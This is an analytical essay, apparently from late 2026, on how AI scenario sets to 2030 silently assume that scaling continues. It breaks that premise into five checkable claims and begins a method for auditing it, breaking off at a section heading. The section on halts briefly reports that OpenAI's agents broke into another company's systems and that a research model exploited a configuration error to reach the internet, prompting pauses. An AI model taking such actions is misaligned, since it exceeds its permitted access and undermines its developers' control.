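# Unstated assumptions that AI scaling continues in scenario sets written since ChatGPT

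## What scenario sets, scaling and unstated premises are

A scenario set is two or more descriptions of possible futures that an organisation publishes together so that planners can test a plan against each one. Oil companies, climate scientists and defence ministries used such sets long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, governments, think tanks and AI safety groups have published sets about AI, most of which run to about 2030.

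Many of these scenarios depend on AI scaling continuing. Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, data and parameters to build or run them. The continuation premise is the assumption that scaling continues, and keeps producing gains, until the scenario's end date. It combines five claims, which concern the inputs, the gains they produce, methods, efficiency, and whether anyone stops scaling. Some authors state the premise in the main text, others put it in an annex, and others never mention it.

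### What planners do with a scenario set

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science, explains how to "stress-test" a policy against a set of scenarios. A group imagines that the world is as one scenario describes it, and decides whether the policy is robust there, redundant, or in need of modification. Other groups do the same with the other scenarios, and the facilitator enters the verdicts in a table of policies and scenarios. A policy that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none goes back for revision. If a policy works in only some, the group can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan. Nobody may alter a scenario to make the policy look better.

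Governments use scenario sets to test policies. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) therefore leaves out anything the UK government might do about AI, because a scenario that already contained a policy would be useless for testing one. Businesses use sets in a similar way. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is meant to help company leaders stress-test their assumptions.

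But this exercise cannot show how a plan would fare if something all the scenarios share turned out to be false. Suppose a ministry tests a retraining scheme against four scenarios in which AI systems do most clerical work by 2030. The scheme may succeed in all four, but the ministry will have learned nothing about how well it would work if clerical work in 2030 were much as it is now.

What the columns have in common depends on how people build the set. In the GO-Science method, workshop participants list the drivers of change in a policy area and place each one on a grid by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. An important driver with an uncertain outcome is a critical uncertainty, which the scenarios are designed to vary. GO-Science calls an important driver with a certain outcome a predetermined element. The sorting takes about two hours, and participants can easily adopt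 a continuation premise during it without quite deciding to. If they regard ever-growing computing power as settled, they class it as certain and every scenario assumes it.

The simplest way to get from critical uncertainties to scenarios is to cross two of them, which gives four futures. GO-Science did this for a study of British society under net-zero emissions, with economic growth and technical progress on one axis and social cohesion and trust on the other. Two axes are often too few for AI, so several groups have turned to morphological analysis, which handles more uncertainties by checking each outcome against every other and discarding combinations that could not occur together. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how its staff built their first AI set this way. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and experts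 voted for a final five. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, started from nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. It grouped the combinations that remained into about ten stories, then changed them further after expert feedback.

This is a real procedure, but it also takes a good deal of judgement about which factors to include at the start, which combinations are implausible, and which of the remaining ones are interesting. GO-Science concedes in its toolkit that choosing scenarios is "as much art as science".

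### Single-path narratives and forecasts

People also use the word "scenario" for a single-path narrative, which tells one detailed future in chronological order. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, is a scenario in this sense, though it branches near the end. When CFG listed the works it had learned from, it separated Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* from the multi-branch sets because the story follows one timeline.

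Describing a single path in detail forces the writer to commit to what happens in the spring of a given year, who does it and why. This is much harder than writing that AI will transform the economy, but it lets readers check the claims as the dates go by. The drawback is that a single path provides only one future to test a plan against. Each added detail also makes the whole story less likely to come true, since every detail has to come true, even though a detailed story often feels more believable than a bare one.

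A forecast, in the strict sense, attaches a probability to an outcome, such as a 30% chance of some event by 2030. Someone who makes many such forecasts can be scored on their accuracy. GO-Science describes most forecasting models as projecting past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, which is why they become less reliable as the horizon lengthens and the system changes. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), an overview of scenario analysis in climate, energy and law, describes scenarios as resting on plausible assumptions about the future rather than on extrapolation from the past. If that is right, assumptions matter more in a scenario than in almost any other kind of writing about the future, and leaving one out is a more serious omission.

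Writers of AI scenario sets tend to refuse to give probabilities. GO-Science puts them outside the scope of its 2026 set. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) assign none in their OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, because they think the uncertainty is too great. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. These are decent reasons, but without probabilities hardly any outcome can show a set to be wrong, so a critic has to ask which futures it leaves out.

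New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns in its guidance that people can mistake scenarios for predictions. The mistake is most understandable when something is the same in every scenario in a set. If a set describes five different futures and all of them include far more capable AI, a reader will reasonably conclude that its writers expect it.

The categories overlap. Hobbs and colleagues use trend extrapolation to make their scenarios concrete, and the AI Futures Project maintains a separate quantitative model of when AI milestones might arrive. The labels still help readers know what kind of support to look for.

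### Scaling

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, contains a huge quantity of numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the model. A computer runs examples through it, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next attempt closer. Training requires data (the examples) and compute (the computing power, counted in operations or in chips).

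The first big stage is pretraining. The task is to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and in the course of it the model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of what looks like reasoning. Researchers noticed that models improve predictably as parameters, data and compute increase, and they call these regularities scaling laws. A simple version is a power law,

$$L = aC^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from past models. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%. The next 11% would take another factor of ten. Steady improvement therefore needs inputs that multiply, and a claim about AI in 2030 quickly turns into a claim about chips, electricity and money.

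Hobbs and colleagues report that since 2010 the number of parameters in leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year, the training data 2.6-fold, and the training compute more than fourfold. At that rate, training compute grows about a thousandfold in five years. As a result, the cost of the compute for training a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024.

However, lower prediction error does not necessarily make a model more useful. Hobbs and colleagues note that theory partly supports the scaling laws but does not guarantee that further scaling will keep yielding improvements of practical value. CFG similarly notes, on a background page to its scenarios, that scaling laws are observations about the past and that progress could level off.

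Since 2024, "scaling" has covered more than pretraining. That year OpenAI released o1, the first of what developers call reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. To build them, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards productive steps or correct results. They also let the model use more inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer. Working through many steps takes more compute than replying immediately, but it often produces a better answer.

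This matters for reading scenarios because "scaling continues" may be true of one kind of scaling and false of another. According to Hobbs and colleagues, gains from reasoning training seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pretraining, and progress is likely to be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and some programming. An author who used the phrase in 2023 mostly had bigger pretraining runs in mind. In 2026 it could refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute or a mixture, so a careful author would specify which.

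Many recent sets measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At that rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon, so 50% figures are not comparable with the 80% figures that Hobbs and colleagues use to chart their scenarios.

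GO-Science, citing METR, puts the 50% horizon on software tasks at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. CFG, writing in 2025, cited METR for a doubling every seven months over the previous six years. Extending the trend to 2030 would give very different answers at the two rates. GO-Science also cautions that the measure is specific to certain tasks and allows for a lot of failure, so a long horizon in software does not imply the same independence in, for example, a hospital.

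### Premises that a text leaves out

An unstated premise is a claim that a text needs for its conclusions but does not make. Suppose someone says that the bakery shuts at six and it is only five, so we can have fresh bread tonight. Both facts could be true and the conclusion false if the bakery has sold out. The argument needs the unstated premise that there is bread left.

A missing claim counts as an unstated premise only if the argument needs it. The speaker did not mention the price of flour either, but the argument works without it. One can test this by supposing that the missing claim is false and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If the bakery is sold out, the conclusion does not follow. Likewise, if a text concludes that ministers must prepare for AI systems that run whole companies in 2030, one can suppose that progress stopped in 2027 and check how much of the advice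 still holds.

Authors can treat a premise they need in four ways. They can leave it unsaid. They can state it only in an annex, where a minister given a two-page summary is unlikely to see it. CFG, for example, gives its growth rates for training compute in a methodology appendix. They can declare it as a condition. The GO-Science toolkit has a standard phrase for this, "if current trends continue", which labels the central line through a widening cone of futures. Or they can vary the premise between scenarios, so that it holds in one future and fails in another. Hobbs and colleagues vary the pace of progress this way, and it stalls in one of their futures.

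If a scenario set states the premise that scaling continues, readers can judge for themselves how likely it is, but they still have no plan for a future in which it fails. Varying the premise gives them such a future to plan for. A set whose slowest future has fast progress and whose quickest has very fast progress varies only the speed and assumes throughout that scaling continues. A set can also vary one part of the premise and leave another unstated, for instance by varying how much compute companies can buy without mentioning that a government might stop them from using it.

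An unstated premise can still be true. Anyone who silently assumed in March 2024 that AI would keep improving quickly was, on METR's figures, much closer to right over the next two years than anyone who planned for a plateau, though the figures alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from scaling. An author may also leave a premise out because the intended readers all take it for granted. But planners will not watch for the failure of an assumption that nobody has pointed out to them, and they cannot tell which parts of the advice would still hold if it failed.

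An audit is a systematic reading of a text to find which parts of the continuation premise it needs and where its authors state them. Seven well-known texts since ChatGPT are good candidates:

- GO-Science, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*: dated January 2024, published April 2025; scenario set to 2030.
- GO-Science, *AI Scenarios 2030*: June 2026; scenario set to 2030.
- Hobbs and colleagues for the OECD, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*: February 2026; scenario set to 2030.
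- CFG, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*: content fixed in April 2025; scenario set, with one scenario running to 2032.
- World Economic Forum, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*: January 2026; scenario set to 2030.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*: June 2024; single-path narrative to about 2030.
- AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*: April 2025; single-path narrative to 2030.

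## Breaking "scaling continues" into claims that can be checked

Nobody can check "scaling continues" as a single claim because it combines several things that could each continue or stop. The table lists the five claims that make up this premise.

| Claim | What it asserts | What to measure | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | Leading developers go on multiplying their compute, and the money, chips, power and data behind it, at about the recent rate | Operations per training run, spending, chip sales, gigawatts, size of datasets | Compute for leading models doubles each year, or less, where it used to grow four- or fivefold |
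| Inputs keep buying capability | Each multiplication of inputs still makes models clearly better at useful tasks | Capability indices, time horizons, trials on real work | Compute keeps growing and new models hardly do better on fresh tasks |
| The same methods carry progress | Large language models and their close descendants remain the way forward | The design and training of the leading systems | Progress stalls until somebody invents a different kind of system |
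| Efficiency gains go on | Developers need less compute each year for the same performance | Compute needed to match a fixed score | Matching last year's model costs as much as it did last year |
| Nobody halts it | No government, court or company stops or sharply slows the work | Pauses, bans and licensing rules, and how long they last | The leading developers stop for many months or years |

The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others. For example, chip sales are documented, while predictions about future research methods are largely opinion.

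### Whether the inputs keep growing

Most writers take their figures from the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with data to November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at fourfold to sixfold. Even the bottom of that range means roughly a thousandfold increase in five years:

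$$4^5 = 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}024$$

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives about the same multiple for the largest models of 2030 relative to the leading models at the time of writing. The multiple depends heavily on the annual growth rate. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 3,125, threefold by 243 and 2.5-fold by about 98. An author who writes only that compute "keeps growing" could mean any of these.

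Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the growth in compute.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projects that power demand for frontier AI (the most advanced models) will grow about 2.1-fold a year and that the chips and buildings for one of the largest training runs will cost around $200 billion. Text is the input closest to running out. Training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. Epoch AI expects them to fill the gap with images, video and synthetic data (training material generated by AI models). It concludes that no shortage would clearly stop the growth before 2030, though a loss of investor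 confidence or tight regulation might.

Epoch AI's later work gives more reason for doubt. It reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Developers can't quadruple their compute every year for long on that supply. They have managed so far by taking a larger share of the world's chips, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation.

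If their share is 20% and they keep quadrupling each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

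Longer training runs are another source of growth that may end. Epoch AI estimates that they account for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers would reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continued. The limit may matter less than this suggests, because *AI in 2030* also mentions reports that leading runs had settled at about two months.

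The fivefold trend is hard to check because developers have become secretive. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models since early 2025. The largest training run it knows of is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and METR had already tested that model by July 2025. Anyone who says that training compute is on trend in 2026 is mostly inferring it from chips and power.

Some growth in computing capacity looks safe to assume for the next year or two because construction is under way. The largest known data centre has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. A thousandfold increase by 2030 is a much bolder claim, and it depends on someone paying for the expansion in 2029.

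### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because language cannot be predicted perfectly. $A$ and $B$ set how much a small model and limited data add to the loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast those amounts shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and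 $\beta = 0.28$.

The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. Putting these in gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times the data takes about a hundred times the compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. The two penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute brings the loss to 1.75. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the data and got a curve of the same shape but with noticeably different constants, including a floor nearer 1.82, so the second decimal place in these losses is not very reliable.

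The loss is a logarithm, so computing $e^{-L}$ turns it back into a probability. Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. With a hundred times more compute, that rises to 16%, and with ten thousand times more, to 17%. These small gains can accompany large improvements in ability, because most tokens are either easy or hopeless to predict, and the few that depend on following an argument hardly move the average. One can't tell from the formula whether a model at 16% can do a company's accounts when a model at 14% could not.

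### The sceptics' case in 2024, and what happened next

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built on this gap in *AI scaling myths*, a June 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that scaling laws describe perplexity, another way of writing the loss. Users care about whether a model acquires new abilities, and no law governs that. If language models learn only the tasks in their training data, more data will stop helping once it adds no new tasks.

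They also thought that the industry was close to the limit of good training text, and estimated that even YouTube would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used for its Llama 3 models. They warned against trusting a smooth curve, because aeroplane speeds and processor clock speeds both rose for decades and then stopped rising fairly abruptly, with nothing in the earlier trend to show that they would. Language models might scale by a couple more factors of ten, they wrote, or "we may already be done".

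AI capabilities kept improving after mid-2024, so plans made then that assumed an immediate plateau were mistaken. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

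But the essay holds up better than that suggests. Models without reasoning training have improved by only 6 points a year on the same index. The comparison is not entirely fair to the older approach, because developers had little reason to put their best work into such models once reasoning models existed. Still, it suggests that much of the progress since 2024 came from something other than the bigger pretraining runs that Narayanan and Kapoor were criticising. They also named code as a domain where models might improve by generating their own training material, though they expected such domains to be exceptions. Much of the current disagreement is about how large that exception is.

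Epoch AI distinguishes three things people mean when they say that scaling is "hitting a wall". The loss might fall less than the formula predicts, though there is scarcely any public evidence of that. The loss might fall as predicted while practical skills improve less than expected. Or scaling might work as before but cost too much, which Epoch AI finds compelling as a description of what is getting harder. On skills, it points to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model that scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on a test of PhD-level science questions. Earlier models had gained about 14% on that test for each tenfold increase in compute, so GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend.

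That is decent evidence, though it comes from a multiple-choice exam. Across many models, training compute correlates with scores on the same exam with an R² of 0.45, so compute accounts for a bit less than half of the variation. The rest comes from differences in data, design and training, and perhaps from luck.

### Time horizons, and what they leave out

METR's time horizon is the most popular attempt to measure something closer to useful work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it because nobody could say what a benchmark score meant in practice. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and sets AI agents the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which one can write as

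$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $k$ is how steeply success falls off, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster in recent years. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of the change came from revised estimates for existing models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Someone who extrapolated from the old tasks in December and the new ones in February would have got quite different forecasts for 2030, even though the models were the same.

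By the spring, even the new task set was too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running tracker, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The set has too few long tasks that a very capable model might fail.

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems much more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

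Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons came in the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

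A bigger worry is the kind of task in the set. METR needs tasks that a computer can mark, with clear instructions and no need to know a project's history. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It compares a model with a two-hour horizon to a new hire working for two hours, rather than to somebody who knows the job.

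In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Four months at one company is a short series, but scenario writers most need evidence from real work, since their scenarios are about offices and hospitals.

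In November 2026, METR published its newest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The evaluations include much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

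Increasing inputs has clearly kept improving AI's capability on tasks where a computer can check the answer. For work that depends on judgement, the claim that it does so is closer to a reasonable hope. A scenario in which AI runs a ministry therefore depends on that claim much more than one in which AI writes most software by 2030.

### Whether the same methods carry progress

Developers have changed what they scale since 2024, so older texts are tricky to interpret. In a text from 2023, "scaling" usually means scaling pretraining alone, without reinforcement learning or inference compute.

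Reinforcement learning in effect turns compute into training data, so a shortage of human text matters less. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the successful ones become training material. Someone has to supply problems whose answers a computer can check, which is easy in mathematics but hard in diplomacy.

The switch may also have produced a one-time burst of growth. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten, and then by five, with only a modest increase in its total budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as everything else. Epoch AI cites reports that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, could soon use as much compute as pretraining. If the unusually fast progress since 2024 came partly from reinforcement learning's growing share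 of compute, a straight line fitted to those years will overestimate later progress.

A 2023 text can thus be wrong about scaling as it defined the term and still describe 2026 rather well. It may have assumed that larger pretraining runs on human text would produce capable AI agents, which did arrive, but largely by another route. Whether that route counts as the same method depends on how broadly one defines the method. Epoch AI sees a case for both answers. Reasoning models look like a continuation because many researchers had predicted that models would need to make better use of compute when answering, and because reinforcement learning also improves with compute. But hardly anyone could have predicted the size of the jump from the earlier trend.

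For its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across practically all cognitive tasks.

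This is a weaker objection to the continuation premise than people often claim. The respondents answered a question about AGI with no deadline, and most 2030 scenarios require far less than AGI. One could agree with the 76% and still expect today's methods to automate a good deal of office work. The respondents also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. But the survey does directly challenge scenarios that have AGI by 2030. An author who expects a new invention to fill the gap can no longer use a compute trend to predict when AGI will arrive, because the timing of inventions isn't predictable.

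### Efficiency, and why it may depend on compute

An efficiency gain means reaching the same performance with less compute. Developers achieve this through better model designs, cleaner data and better training procedures. One effect, which Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024, was that GPT-4o cost users a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as good.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold per year in a January 2025 essay. Over five years, the low end of the paper's interval compounds to about 20-fold and the high end to about 4,000-fold.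 This uncertainty is as large as any in the compute forecasts, but scenario writers mention it much less often.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency may depend on growth in compute, in which case a chip shortage would slow them too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. If researchers had made the same discoveries but kept their models small, they would have gained far less.

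Finding improvements takes compute as well, since researchers have to test their ideas. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Doubling both labour and chips doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. AI systems can supply labour but not chips, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would need about 3.5 times the labour to double its rate of progress.

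Tadepalli was replying to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed look so far inside a leading developer. METR spent 11 weeks working with the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

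Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers get faster will also give them more compute for experiments. This is separate from the compute used in the final training run, which METR had ruled out. When he includes experiment compute, he puts AI's share of the speed-up below half.

The headline speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

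Efficiency in running models is easier to see. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over one year while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of compute grew about 1.8-fold.

Efficiency gains are real and probably large, and they may currently be speeding up. But an author who says that efficiency will make up for a shortage of chips has to explain what chips researchers will use to test their ideas.

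### Whether anybody halts it

Until the summer of 2026, scenario writers could treat a pause as a thought experiment. Then OpenAI had two.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found preliminary signs that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

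In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the company, which is quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

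These pauses show that a leading developer will pause training when its own models alarm it, and that a short pause matters little to a 2030 scenario. The two pauses total 25 days. If compute grows fourfold a year, losing 25 days of growth leaves a developer with about 9% less compute at the end date than it would otherwise have had. The actual loss would be smaller, because data centre construction continues during a pause. A full year without growth, by contrast, would cut five years' growth from 1,024-fold to 256-fold.

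Permanent precautions could delay scaling more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. If a developer needed 20% more compute for everything, it would face a one-time delay of about seven weeks, assuming its compute grows fourfold a year.

Unlike the other four claims, this one cannot be assessed by extending a trend. A halt would be a decision, and the obvious trigger is an accident worse than the ones in 2026. Nobody can predict the date of such an accident from a chart. A scenario author who assumes that no halt will come is making a political forecast. Fast progress makes that forecast harder to defend, because more capable models give governments more reason to step in.

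### How the claims fail separately

The trends grouped under "scaling continues" have already partly diverged. Growth in chip sales slowed sharply after 2023, while the capability index began rising faster. Models without reasoning training improved slowly while the leading models improved quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training while the rest of the industry kept going.

The consequences for a scenario depend on which claim fails. By a rough calculation, a shortage of chips would delay a scenario without cancelling it. Forecasters multiply compute growth by efficiency growth to get the growth in what they call effective compute. With fourfold compute growth and 2.8-fold efficiency gains, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. If compute growth drops to 2.5-fold and efficiency gains hold up, effective compute grows 7-fold a year, and a developer needs five years to make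 about as much progress as it would have made in four, which delays the scenario by a year. If efficiency gains also fall to 1.8-fold, because researchers lack compute for experiments, five years bring only about as much progress as three did before. Some researchers have modelled the link between compute growth and time horizons directly.

A failure of capability would look different, and at first it would be hard to see for a planner who tracked only chips and power. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so construction would continue long after new models began to disappoint. If current methods stopped producing gains, the same data centres might still be available for new methods, and progress could resume suddenly after years of very little. An imposed halt could leave every technical trend intact, with the chips and know-how ready to use once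 someone lifted it.

The claims affect one another over time. Epoch AI's forecast describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better models. Disappointing models would therefore reduce the supply of compute after a couple of years, and the shortage would then slow the search for efficiency. An author who assigns each claim a probability and multiplies them as if the claims were independent will get the wrong answer.

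## How to find the premise in a scenario set

An auditor can find the premise that AI scaling continues by applying six tests to a scenario set: a location search, a floor test, a negation test, a date test, a link test and a citation test. Most of the ideas behind them come from intelligence analysis, argumentation theory and climate research, where people have looked for unstated assumptions for much longer.

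To see how the tests work, suppose that in March 2026 a labour ministry publishes a ten-sentence document containing three scenarios for 2030, called Landslide, Drizzle and Frost.

| No. | Part | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary | Developers will keep getting the same performance from less computing power, so by 2030 every office will be able to afford AI. |
| 2 | Landslide | By 2029 AI agents complete month-long projects alone, and firms have cut a third of their clerical jobs. |
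| 3 | Landslide | Three companies own all the leading models, because nobody else can afford to train one. |
| 4 | Drizzle | By 2030 AI agents complete week-long projects, though most firms pay a clerk to check the results. |
| 5 | Frost | After a fatal accident in 2029, governments ban the training of larger models. |
| 6 | Frost | Firms keep the agents they already have, which complete week-long projects. |
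| 7 | Advice | The ministry should retrain 200,000 clerks by 2029. |
| 8 | Advice | It should cap the prices that the three leading developers charge. |
| 9 | Advice | It should count every year how many firms use AI. |
| 10 | Annex | The ministry assumes that compute for leading models keeps growing fourfold a year, as a recent think-tank report found. |

### Searching for the words

In the location search, the auditor checks the whole document, including footnotes and annexes, for every mention of compute, data, energy, architecture (the basic design of a model) and scaling. Compute may appear as chips, data centres or the cost of training, and energy as electricity or the grid. The auditor also searches for "continue", "trend", "plateau", "breakthrough", "pause" and "ban", because authors often reveal the premise without using a technical term. The auditor notes whether each mention is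 in the summary, the narrative, the method section or an annex.

The ministry's document has four relevant sentences. The summary mentions efficiency, the scenarios mention training costs and a ban, and the only figure for compute is in the annex. The ministry wrote nothing about data, energy or architecture.

A word search misses phrases like "ever more powerful systems", so the auditor also has to read the document. The search can also find passages that mention a relevant term without stating the premise. For example, an author can write three pages on how much water data centres use without saying whether anyone will build more of them.

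### Comparing the slowest scenario with existing systems

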